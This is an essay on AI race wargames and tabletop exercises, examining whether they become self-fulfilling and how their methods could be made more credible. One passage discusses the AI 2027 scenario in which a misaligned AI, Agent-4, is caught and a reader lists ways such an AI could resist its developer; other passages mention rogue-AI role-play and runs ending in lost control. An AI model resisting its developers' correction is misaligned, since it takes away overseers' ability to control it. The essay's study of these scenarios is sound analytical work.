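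The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), described this process as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. In Merton's main example, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. In another example, which is closer to an AI race, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, until their growing stockpiles help to cause the war.

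A slightly looser definition is more useful for exercises. A self-fulfilling conclusion is one that becomes more likely to come true because people believe it and act on it. Under this definition, the officials' belief about China did not have to be completely false. If playing raised the chance of a race from 30 to 50 percent, the exercise contributed to the race, even though the race might have happened anyway.

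### Circular, self-fulfilling and self-defeating conclusions

A circular conclusion restates an assumption built into the exercise, whether or not anyone outside believes it. A self-defeating conclusion is a warning that leads people to prevent what it describes. In a footnote, Merton calls this the "suicidal prophecy".

| Conclusion | Effect of believing it | Example from an AI race exercise |
|---|---|---|
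| Circular | none needed | Teams can win only by building AGI first, and the organisers report that states race |
| Self-fulfilling | makes the event more likely | Officials see China cheat in play, reject a real pause and start a race |
| Self-defeating | makes the event less likely | Officials see both sides lose control of rushed AI, agree on inspections and avoid the race |

An exercise's conclusion can be both circular and self-fulfilling. If the rules reward only the first team to build AGI, every run will contain a race. Officials who take those races as evidence about China may then start a real one.

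Later events are a poor guide to which kind of conclusion an exercise produced. After a race, the organisers could say that they had predicted it, while critics of a successful inspection treaty could call the exercise that inspired it alarmist. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) makes this kind of error part of the definition, so that at least some of the people involved must fail to see how their belief helped to produce the outcome and assume that the belief was true from the start. To judge an exercise's effect, a historian would need to know what the rival was planning before anyone acted on the exercise.

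The worry that AI exercises encourage a real race depends on four premises:

1. Exercises change what people believe about an AI race.
2. Some of those people can influence governments or AI companies.
3. Their new beliefs lead them to act more competitively.
4. Rivals respond by competing harder too.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that the new beliefs make people more competitive.

### What players and facilitators come to believe

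The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising say running the game changed their beliefs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that their concern about the consequences of a race, and especially about a direct military conflict over AI, has "grown significantly". They had watched teams losing the race feel justified in attacking because they saw a rival's advanced AI as a threat to their existence.

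But the facilitators ruled on the moves that alarmed them. A facilitator who fears war may describe a rival's lead as more threatening, see the losing team attack, and then fear war even more. The facilitators also ran the game during years of rapid AI progress, which would probably have worried them anyway.

They make a more modest claim about players, that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible", without claiming that such changes are common. In their experience, playing made it easier to discuss transformative AI in professional settings where the subject might otherwise seem too speculative, and players who arrived confident about how AI would develop left less certain. They describe these as impressions formed during and just after play.

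CSER says it surveyed players before and after runs, and the facilitators promised a separate evaluation by Mani and colleagues, using surveys and interviews. The evaluation's results do not appear to have been published, so outsiders cannot tell how many players changed their minds, in which direction or for how long.

Adler reported a change of mind after a single afternoon playing a rogue AI. This shows that an exercise can change a player's views, but players whose views stay the same have less reason to write an essay about the experience.

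One workshop suggests that discussion alone may not change participants' views much. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes forecasters and experts who estimated how likely a US government-led project was to build very advanced AI, discussed the question, and estimated again. Their first estimates accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in their final ones (R² = 0.9). A shift that everyone shared, such as ten points each, would not lower this figure, but the report also says that most participants did not change their estimates significantly.

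The workshop involved no role-play. Role-play may be more persuasive because players experience the pressure themselves. Organisers could test this by having half of a group play a run while the other half reads an account of it, then comparing how much each half's answers to the same questions have changed three months later. If both halves' answers have changed equally, the change would be due to the story rather than to playing.

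### Who plays and who listens

Exercises reach people with influence. Google DeepMind says more than 250 people have played Intelligence Rising, including participants from governments and technology firms. The company was impressed enough to help design its own game about AI in science. In 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a day-long exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, though it called its findings preliminary.

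A 2026 documentary, also called *Intelligence Rising*, is meant for a wider audience. It follows a wargame designed by Marc Warner, an AI entrepreneur, whose players include the retired American general Stanley McChrystal and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, according to the programme of SXSW London. The film's fundraising page says its makers want to show it to decision-makers and "motivate governments to act".

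All this shows that the exercises reached officials, but not that they influenced them. Nobody has shown that even Dark Winter, whose tapes the US vice president watched, changed vaccination policy. A minister may enjoy an exercise and still return to the same budget, advisers and political constraints.

### From exercises to *AI 2027* and Plan A

The AI Futures Project is the clearest example of exercises feeding into public argument. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues say their scenario, *AI 2027*, drew on "more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of different people". With 8 to 14 players per run, involving 200 different people would take between 15 and 25 runs. They do not say which events in the scenario came from play, so readers cannot separate what players did from what the authors already believed.

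One exchange with a reader gives a glimpse of how the *AI 2027* authors used their wargames. In one ending of the story, the company catches its most advanced AI, Agent-4, and cuts off the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate. The reader asked about this ending and listed ways a misaligned AI could resist its developer. One author replied that "none of this happened in our wargames." This author had considered the problem before and kept the story as it was, but called the reader's objection the best so far.

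The absence of a move from play is weak evidence that it would not happen. If players would try the move in a fraction s of runs, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is

(1 − s)ⁿ

With no examples in 15 to 25 runs, the 95 percent upper limit on s is between 11 and 18 percent. But only runs in which a misaligned AI is about to be caught are relevant. If there were five of those, the upper limit would be 45 percent.

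These limits also apply only to human players, not to an AI that can plan better than they can. A move's absence is more informative when players knew about the move and had reason to make it. If every AI player had considered letting a competitor steal a copy of the model and rejected it as too risky, their reasons would be worth reading.

Scenarios also influence exercises. The exercise Adler joined took its pace of AI progress from *AI 2027*, a scenario that earlier exercises had helped to shape. So if new runs end much as the scenario does, they are not independent support for it.

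*AI 2027* attracted far more attention than any exercise behind it. The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to the website, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Vance had worried about China long before *AI 2027* appeared, so the interview doesn't show that the scenario changed anyone's mind in the White House.

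The team followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. In August, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a law and national security publication, that the team hoped to build on the success of *AI 2027*. The new scenario assumes that governments do what the team recommends, such as making AI research in the United States and China transparent to both countries. If governments did this because they had read the plan and believed in it, the scenario would be self-fulfilling, as the team intends.

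Kokotajlo found it encouraging that, after the plan came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for governments to be able to slow AI development. Kokotajlo did not claim that the plan had caused the letter, and the order of events does not establish that it did. Exercises contributed to a forecast, the forecast reached a very large audience, and its success led to a second scenario. These steps are documented, but no published evidence connects them to a particular decision by a government or company.

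### Whether fear of a race makes leaders race

Researchers worried about the language of an AI race well before *AI 2027*. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of describing AI development as one. They argued that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. They also looked for descriptions that would encourage cooperation instead. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), likewise argued that the "AI arms race" narrative "introduces significant new risks".

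An exercise with national teams and a finishing line repeats this narrative for several hours. Whether that makes a leader more competitive depends on what the leader stands to gain by racing. Suppose the outcomes are worth the following amounts to the United States, and China faces the same choice:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

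If American leaders think China will race with probability p, holding back is better for them when

4(1 − p) > 3(1 − p) + 2p

which means that p is less than one-third. An exercise that raised their estimate from 20 to 40 percent would persuade them to race. China would then do better by racing too, and both countries would end up with 2 instead of 4.

If racing while China held back were worth 5 instead of 3, the United States would do better to race, whatever China did. An exercise that changed American leaders' beliefs about China could then neither start nor prevent a race. The self-fulfilling process requires leaders who would prefer mutual restraint if they could rely on it. People who think the winner of an AI race will dominate the world tend to doubt that such leaders exist.

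Exercises can also change what leaders think a race is worth. In the Paris run, the teams distrusted each other and kept racing, and then everyone died. An American official who believed all of it might raise p, the chance that China races, to 40 percent, but also conclude that racing is more dangerous. If each of the two values for racing falls by 1, holding back is better whenever p is below two-thirds, so the official would be less willing to race despite being more suspicious of China.

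Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, hopes for this kind of change. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview about the film, he argued that the race changes once people fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to a rival. But in the calculation, an official who is 80 percent sure that China will race still does better by racing, even with the lower values. Fear of a shared disaster therefore changes the decision only if the official also has some confidence that China won't race.

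Most people known to have drawn policy lessons from AI exercises have moved towards supporting cooperation. Intelligence Rising's facilitators came to see agreements that protect each state's autonomy as critical to a good outcome. Gruetzemacher told Axios that it would be great for members of the Trump administration to play, because the game could help them realise that AI development needs some coordination. Kokotajlo's team wrote a scenario about a race and later a plan for avoiding one.

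But they were all worried about AI safety before they played or ran anything. A defence official might draw the opposite lesson from the same run, much as the players in RAND's Two Moonshots who most feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI. There seems to be no public case of anyone competing harder because of an AI exercise, which makes the step from belief to competition the weakest part of the argument. Such cases could easily exist unnoticed, though, because officials who play in private rarely publish what they learned.

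Organisers could collect the missing evidence by asking players, before and after each run, how likely the rival is to race and whether they would accept a pause that inspectors could verify. If players became more suspicious and less willing to accept a pause, the worry would have real support. If they became more suspicious but also more willing to accept one, the exercise would be closer to a self-defeating warning.

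### How rivals respond

There is better historical evidence that competition provokes competition. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead. The Kennedy administration expanded the American missile force anyway. The Soviet Union built up its own force, and by about 1970 had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to build, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, so the mistaken belief was at most one cause of the Soviet lead.

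AI policy has followed a similar sequence, and its causes are just as hard to establish. CNAS notes that China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, that the White House later announced an American AI initiative, and that more than a dozen governments had national initiatives by 2019. Some of these governments were probably responding to one another, but any government might invest in a technology that promises economic growth, whatever its rivals do.

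A rival also responds to what it can observe, such as spending, export bans and new data centres. An exercise can therefore provoke a rival only after changing a decision that the rival can see. China, for example, would not react to an American exercise that changed only what officials said in private meetings.

An exercise held today cannot start a race that is already under way. Even in 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that race rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including companies' competition for a small pool of researchers. But an exercise could still make the race worse, for example by convincing a government that safety tests take too long or that negotiating with the other side is pointless.

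### Proud Prophet

People who believe that exercises can reveal the harm competition can do often cite Proud Prophet, a secret American exercise in June 1983 about a war with the Soviet Union. The strategist Paul Bracken writes in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, took part and used actual war plans. By his account, when the American side tried limited nuclear strikes to make the Soviet Union back down, the team playing the Soviet Union retaliated. The war escalated, and half a billion people died in the first exchanges.

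Bracken argues that the result discredited several ideas then popular in the Pentagon, including limited nuclear war, and that the Reagan administration toned down its language about nuclear weapons afterwards. If so, Proud Prophet made the outcome it depicted less likely, because officials who had seen where their plans led were less inclined to carry them out.

The timing makes Proud Prophet's effect on Reagan doubtful. He had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Later in 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". That November, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials, and their alarm may also have contributed to his more conciliatory tone in 1984. NATO kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, and new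 American missiles arrived in West Germany five months after Proud Prophet. The exercise may well have ended particular plans inside the Pentagon, where Weinberger and Vessey had the authority to drop them, but there is much less reason to credit it with changing the whole administration's policy.

The precedent is even harder to apply to AI. The United States could give up limited nuclear strikes without a promise from the Soviet Union, because it kept enough weapons to deter an attack. But a president who slowed American AI companies alone might hand the lead to China. For an AI exercise to have the effect that Bracken attributes to Proud Prophet, American officials would have to leave it more afraid of the race and also reasonably confident that China would hold back. A secret run in which Americans play a cheating China could easily increase their fear while destroying that confidence.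 A joint run with Chinese officials would at least let each side see whether the other was afraid of the same thing.

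## What makes an exercise's conclusions credible

Before officials change a plan because of an exercise, they need to know which of its findings would still hold with different players, adjudicators and note-takers. Even findings from the same run can differ in this respect.

A single run can expose a missing plan. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a homeland security exercise in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally in a disaster. It had expected the help to arrive without a request. The agency could trust this finding without repeating the exercise because it could look up the procedure. Similarly, players in an AI exercise might discover that no official has the authority to shut down a private data centre, which a lawyer could quickly check.

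Most findings are harder to check. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge that wargames produce "indicative". At best, it points to things that could happen and to causes and effects that may also exist outside the game. An engineer can trust calculations for a bridge because the formulas and materials are well understood, but a wargame designer doesn't know all the factors that matter in a war. The designer of a takeoff exercise knows even less about what matters in a takeoff. Their games therefore leave some factors out, and nobody can be sure how important those were.

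According to Rubel, how much an outcome means depends on how the game is adjudicated. If realistic, fixed rules decide the results, an analyst can trace the outcome back to the decisions that caused it. Under free adjudication, umpires sometimes choose the situation they need for the next turn and then work out what must have happened to produce it. Rubel thinks such games are useful for finding defects in plans but cannot show "who would win". By this standard, an American victory in a freely adjudicated AI race exercise is not evidence that the United States would win a real race.

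Luck can affect an exercise's outcome even when the rules are fixed. In a board game at the War College, a small Red force decisively defeated a larger Blue fleet after rolling a 1 or a 2 on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The chance of this was about 3 in 10,000 (0.2⁵). An analyst who saw only that run might have concluded that small fleets beat large ones.

### Role-play as a forecast

The best evidence that role-play can predict real decisions comes from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) tested three forecasting methods on six real conflicts, most of them disguised so that participants would not recognise them. Some students read a description and picked the likeliest decision from a short list. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, did the same. Other students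 acted out the conflict in the roles of the people involved, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast. The role-players were right 64 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent and the students who used only their judgement 28 percent.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and dropped one in which the parties did not interact. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

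| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in a steel plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
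| Iraq, Syria and the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in every conflict. Repeating the role-plays also helped, because the most common result was correct in seven of the eight conflicts.

Imagining the other side's position does not seem to be enough to predict the decisions made in a conflict. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 students to think through the roles in nine conflicts without acting them out. The naval postgraduates were right 31 percent of the time and the students 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time, probably because people had to respond to one another. Structured comparison with similar past cases was 45 percent accurate, according to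 Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*.

These experiments have several weaknesses, most of which Green acknowledges. Eight conflicts is a small sample. Researchers listed the possible decisions for six of them after the conflict had ended, whereas a forecaster working beforehand might leave out the decision eventually made. For three conflicts, most of the five people Green asked to rate the options thought none fully matched what had happened. There is also no sign that the game theorists built formal models, so the experiments tested their judgement rather than game theory. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the biases in the first study favoured game theory. However, Armstrong was not a neutral critic, because he had supplied three of the conflicts from his own earlier research on role-playing.

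Even if the results are right, they may not carry over to AI exercises. The role-players predicted one decision in a dispute whose facts were already known. A run about an AI race contains a long chain of decisions, each depending on earlier ones. If players had a 62 percent chance of predicting each of five decisions correctly, and these chances were independent, they would get all five right only about 9 percent of the time (0.62⁵).

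The role-players also needed no adjudicator, because Green wanted to predict the decision they were making, and none of them had to play a superintelligence.

An AI exercise is most like Green's experiments when it covers one decision by a few human parties in a well-described situation. The Euphrates dispute, in which two governments moved towards war while a third mediated, resembles a negotiation over inspecting data centres. Several independent groups playing that negotiation might predict its result fairly well. Green's work gives much less support to a forecast of the next ten years of AI development.

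### Why many runs can be little evidence

Averaging worked for Green because each group reached its own decision. Rubel describes a military organisation that combined findings from many wargames and gave more weight to those that came up more often. But the same senior experts attended one game after another and made similar comments each time, so the organisation counted some people's opinions several times and treated the repetition as confirmation.

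Runs that share an adjudicator cause a similar problem. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs under the same adjudicator. If r is 0, sharing an adjudicator makes the runs no more alike than any other two. If r is 1, the adjudicator settles the outcome alone. When n runs are divided evenly among adjudicators who each handle m of them, they contain about as much information as this number of independent runs:

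n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Intelligence Rising had 43 runs and three facilitators, so m is about 14.3.

| Correlation r | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 6 |

These values of r are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the real one. The calculation also treats each run as having a single facilitator, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues list 20, 19 and 15 runs for the three facilitators, which adds up to 54, so some runs had more than one.

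Still, the loss of information could be large. If a pattern appeared in 80 percent of 43 independent runs, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. With nine runs, it would be about 26 points, so a reader could not be confident that the pattern occurs in much more than half of such runs.

Adding runs under the same three facilitators would add little evidence. If r is 0.3, doubling the runs from 43 to 86 raises the effective number only from 8.6 to 9.2, and it can never exceed 10, however many runs are added. Dividing the original 43 runs among ten facilitators would have raised the effective number to about 22. Organisers who want stronger evidence should therefore recruit more adjudicators before scheduling more runs.

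The formula covers only differences between adjudicators, so it misses any error they all share, including one caused by an unrealistic rule. League and Dawson, writing about AI players, compare this kind of error to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong weight.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Organisers can test how much an assumption affects the result by changing it and playing again. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, did this in a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports on 24 runs, all played under the same rules. CSIS played a base scenario three times and then varied its assumptions, such as whether Japan let American forces fight from its bases. In most scenarios,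 the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. In one run, Taiwan fought alone and China won.

This design makes the conclusions much more useful. A reader who doubts that the United States would intervene can look at the run in which it stayed out, instead of dismissing the whole study. An AI race exercise could similarly vary the pace of AI progress, whether a model is stolen, or the chance that an AI is aligned across runs.

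Covering many cases leaves few runs for each. Even if three runs of a scenario all end the same way, the 95 percent confidence interval for how often it ends that way is 29 to 100 percent. CSIS later ran 26 wargames about a blockade of Taiwan, described in *Lights Out?*, using a wide variety of scenarios. More variety helps organisers find ways a blockade could escalate, but leaves fewer runs for working out which assumption caused the escalation.

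If the rules in the invasion game overstated how well anti-ship missiles work, varying the scenario would not expose the mistake. The researchers would also have to vary the missiles' performance, or compare the rules with evidence from real weapons. Organisers of AI exercises can vary their assumptions about superintelligence, but they have no real cases to compare them with.

A few runs can support a modest conclusion, as CSIS's work on nuclear escalation shows. In a CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), a war over Taiwan ended in nuclear holocaust in three of 15 runs. The report recommends that the United States prepare to offer China face-saving ways out. That advice requires only that such an ending be possible and very bad. A claim that such a war would end this way one time in five would require far more runs, because the confidence interval for three out of 15 would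 be about 4 to 48 percent even if all 15 runs had used identical scenarios.

### Assigning conditions at random

If organisers choose which groups play which version of an exercise, the groups may differ in ways that explain the result. For example, the more cautious players might get the version with an inspection treaty. Random assignment makes such differences a matter of chance, which researchers can allow for.

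SIGNAL, an online game built by the University of California, Berkeley, and two American nuclear weapons laboratories, used this approach. Players ran three invented countries, and the researchers varied whether the nuclear-armed countries had low-yield weapons as well as larger ones. Software resolved the moves, so no umpire could treat one version more harshly. Schneider and colleagues also used random assignment in their crisis game about cyberweapons.

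Random assignment is expensive because it requires many groups. Suppose an AI race ends in an attack in 50 percent of runs without inspections and 30 percent with them. Researchers would need about 93 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If inspections cut attacks from 80 to 30 percent, they would need about 15 of each. With a series the size of Intelligence Rising, researchers could therefore detect only very large effects, even if every run had a different adjudicator.

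Researchers usually keep the cost down by making the game short and limiting the moves, but they lose the unexpected ideas that players produce in a longer, freer exercise. Random assignment can establish that inspections reduced attacks in the game, but whether inspections would do so between real governments depends on how realistically the game represents those governments.

In freely adjudicated exercises, an adjudicator who believes that inspections work could favour the runs that include them. Someone who does not know the purpose of the comparison should therefore make the rulings, working from a written description of the moves.

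### Checking the rulings

Giving the same moves to several adjudicators would measure the umpire effect, and it is also a quick way to check a single exercise. Five outsiders judging the ten most important moves, at ten minutes per move, would need a little over eight hours in total. If four of the five thought a stolen model would have been useless to China for a year, a story in which China caught up within a month would seem much less credible.

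Experts can also agree on likely results before play. According to Compton and colleagues, the Naval War College has held several forums where military and scientific experts did this for common engagements. AI researchers, security specialists and former officials could prepare a table of results for moves that recur in AI exercises, such as stealing a model or nationalising a company. The table would be less reliable than one for submarines and mines, because the experts would have few cases to draw on.

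A log makes this kind of check possible. Downes-Martin's proposal to study adjudicators as players depends on one, and so does any count of events across runs. Rubel imagines two wargames in which several ships of the same type sink. In one of them, the umpires sank the ships only because they wanted commanders to practise handling reports of losses. Without a log entry recording that reason, an analyst might treat those losses as evidence that the type is vulnerable.

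Intelligence Rising's records fall well short of this. For 17 of the 43 runs, its facilitators completed a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, by how present they were. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the runs. For the rest, they relied on memory, sometimes of events nearly four years earlier. People tend to remember dramatic endings better than dull ones, so a pattern like war in the final turn could seem more common than it was.

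Keeping a log of rulings and the reasons for them takes a notetaker and perhaps a minute per ruling, which slows the exercise slightly. The reasons an adjudicator gives also may not be the real ones. An adjudicator who wanted a more exciting turn may sincerely write that an attack was likely to succeed.

Publishing the rules takes little extra work, although organisers may want to wait until a series is over if players shouldn't know the odds during play. Readers can then look for circular findings, and other groups can run the exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run AI role-plays so that everyone can compare the lessons. Published rules would make that comparison easier, but where they leave a decision to the facilitator's judgement, they won't show readers how the facilitator made it.

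### Separating the jobs

An organiser who designs an exercise, rules on its moves and writes up the findings can introduce the same bias at all three stages. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the report of a working group of experienced wargamers, recommends that an independent board review everything from the objectives to the analysis. It also recommends that sponsors play the opponent rather than adjudicate or play Blue, the side whose plan is being tested. Similarly, an AI forecaster who has predicted a catastrophe could play the official trying hardest to prevent one, while someone else decides whether the official's efforts work.

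Separate analysts are also more likely to report what a sponsor would rather not hear. Rubel calls such findings "whispers". In his example, someone at Japan's rehearsal for Midway asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet. The planners ignored the question because their plan depended on surprise and they had no time to make a new one.

Green tells a similar story about Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. In 1999 its executives role-played the managers of competing generators to find out how a new market would work. They disregarded the behaviour they saw because it was so different from what they thought sensible. A manager later admitted that the role-play "had already foretold the future".

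Separation requires more people and money. Outsiders also have their own interests, and Rubel warns that contractors who hope for more work have a reason to tell sponsors what they want to hear. He prefers academic centres whose staff cannot lose their jobs over an awkward result. But an academic who holds the same views on AI as the organisers would still share their blind spots, despite being financially independent of them.

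Intelligence Rising partly separated facilitating the exercise from drawing conclusions about it. Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the runs, prepared notes from the available forms and led the discussion that produced the findings. The three facilitators each wrote down their answers alone before grouping them together. This made it harder for one facilitator to dominate the others, but it did less to correct for beliefs they shared, since all three had been exchanging lessons from their runs for years.

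### Saying in advance what would count against a belief

Almost any result can seem to confirm a belief once an exercise is over. If teams in an exercise about an AI race refuse to pause, an organiser who fears such a race can say that competition is too strong. If they pause and then cheat, the organiser can say that agreements don't last. If they pause and keep their word, the organiser can say that the players were unrealistically cautious.

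Organisers can make an exercise's conclusions more credible by publishing a prediction before the first run. For example, they might write, "We expect at least seven of ten teams to deploy their AI even when they lose nothing by waiting. If four or fewer do, we will conclude that our scoring rules caused the earlier refusals to wait." Readers would then know that the results could have proved the organisers wrong.

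Green's research shows why expectations are worth recording. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, including academics, police educators and professional mediators, how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-play, but the actual figures were 31 percent and 62 percent. If nobody had asked beforehand, many in the audience might have felt they had known all along that role-play would be more accurate.

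Writing down a prediction takes almost no effort, but the prediction is informative only if the exercise could prove it wrong. The wargamers in Downes-Martin's working group insist that Blue must be able to lose. Likewise, an AI exercise must allow for a takeoff that ends well.

### The case against treating exercises as experiments

Many practitioners think that people who make such demands misunderstand what wargames are for. Compton and colleagues regard wargaming as a qualitative method for studying how people decide under pressure, and say that criticising it for a lack of data is like criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. They think the most valuable part of a wargame is the conversation among players when a plan fails. An experimenter who limits the moves and repeats the same crisis may prevent these conversations.

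The strongest example in favor of free runs is the US Navy's preparation for war with Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz later told the Naval War College that so many people had played the war there, in so many ways, that nothing surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. He was praising his hosts and probably exaggerating, but playing a war in many different ways does help players discover what could happen. If an important event has a 5 percent chance of occurring in any one free run, 20 runs have a 64 percent chance of producing it at least once. A controlled version that leaves out the move leading to the event will never produce it.

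Advocates of experiments mostly accept this. League and Dawson call exploratory and teaching games useful, and want statistics and control groups only for games presented as tests of a hypothesis. They complain that most of the wargames billed as analytic that they have reviewed lack them. At the forum that Burns and colleagues describe, Pauly likewise praised wargames as a research method but warned against using their outcomes to predict.

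The standard of evidence should depend on the claim. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in about a third of their most recent runs, China's need for computing power led it to invade Taiwan and seize the island's chip factories. A single run in which players saw the factories as a reason to invade would be enough to make that possibility worth studying. Reporting that it happened in a third of runs requires a count, a description of how the facilitators ruled on earlier moves and some idea of how much the runs have in common. Organisers who report how often things happened can't defend loose methods by saying they are only exploring.

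Many of the remedies also don't hinder discovery, since players are just as free to invent moves when someone logs the rulings, an outsider writes the analysis or five other people judge the key moves a week later. Historians work to similar standards when they cite documents that others can read. Rubel suggests treating a wargame as artificial military history, in which the analyst establishes what happened and traces each event to the players' decisions and the umpires' rulings, which is impossible without a record of those rulings.

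Repetition, random assignment and limited moves restrict players, so organisers should save them for questions that have already come up in free play. A few open runs might suggest that teams attack when they learn of a rival's breakthrough from a leak instead of an announcement. A short experiment could then vary only how the team hears the news.

### What recent AI exercises do

Among the AI exercises that organisers ran or wrote up in 2025 and 2026, those with AI players come closest to experimental standards.

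| Exercise | One planned change between runs | Different adjudicators for the same moves | Who designed, ruled and analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Day After AGI | none reported | not needed for scripted events | different people within one project |
| Intelligence Rising | none reported | none reported | the same three people, with an outsider leading the final discussion |
| AI Futures Project | set-ups varied, but so did the players | none reported | the project designed it and has not published a full analysis |
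| Payne's nuclear crises | deadlines, but scenarios changed too | not needed under fixed rules | Payne designed and analysed it; the rules decided outcomes |
| League and Dawson's border crisis | yes, with few runs of each version | none reported | League and Dawson designed and analysed it |
| Epstein's replayed moves | yes, the adjudicator | yes, all of them AI models | Epstein designed and analysed it; rulebook and models ruled |

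None of the exercises with human players appears to have randomly assigned conditions, had other people re-judge its key moves, or published a prediction that could have failed. RAND does best at dividing the work, and its reports usually keep to claims that a few runs can support, such as which capabilities players wanted. Intelligence Rising discloses the most, so outsiders can estimate how much evidence its 43 runs provide. They know too little about the AI Futures Project's rules and odds to make a similar estimate.

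Exercises that include human officials have the weakest controls, so the most rigorous exercises provide the least evidence of how officials would behave.

Intelligence Rising could narrow this gap without a large budget. Its developers say the number of facilitators has been growing since 2023. If ten new facilitators each ran the game twice and logged their rulings, those 20 runs would be about as informative as 15 independent runs at an r of 0.3, compared with about nine for the original 43. The advantage would be smaller if the three original facilitators trained all ten to rule as they do.
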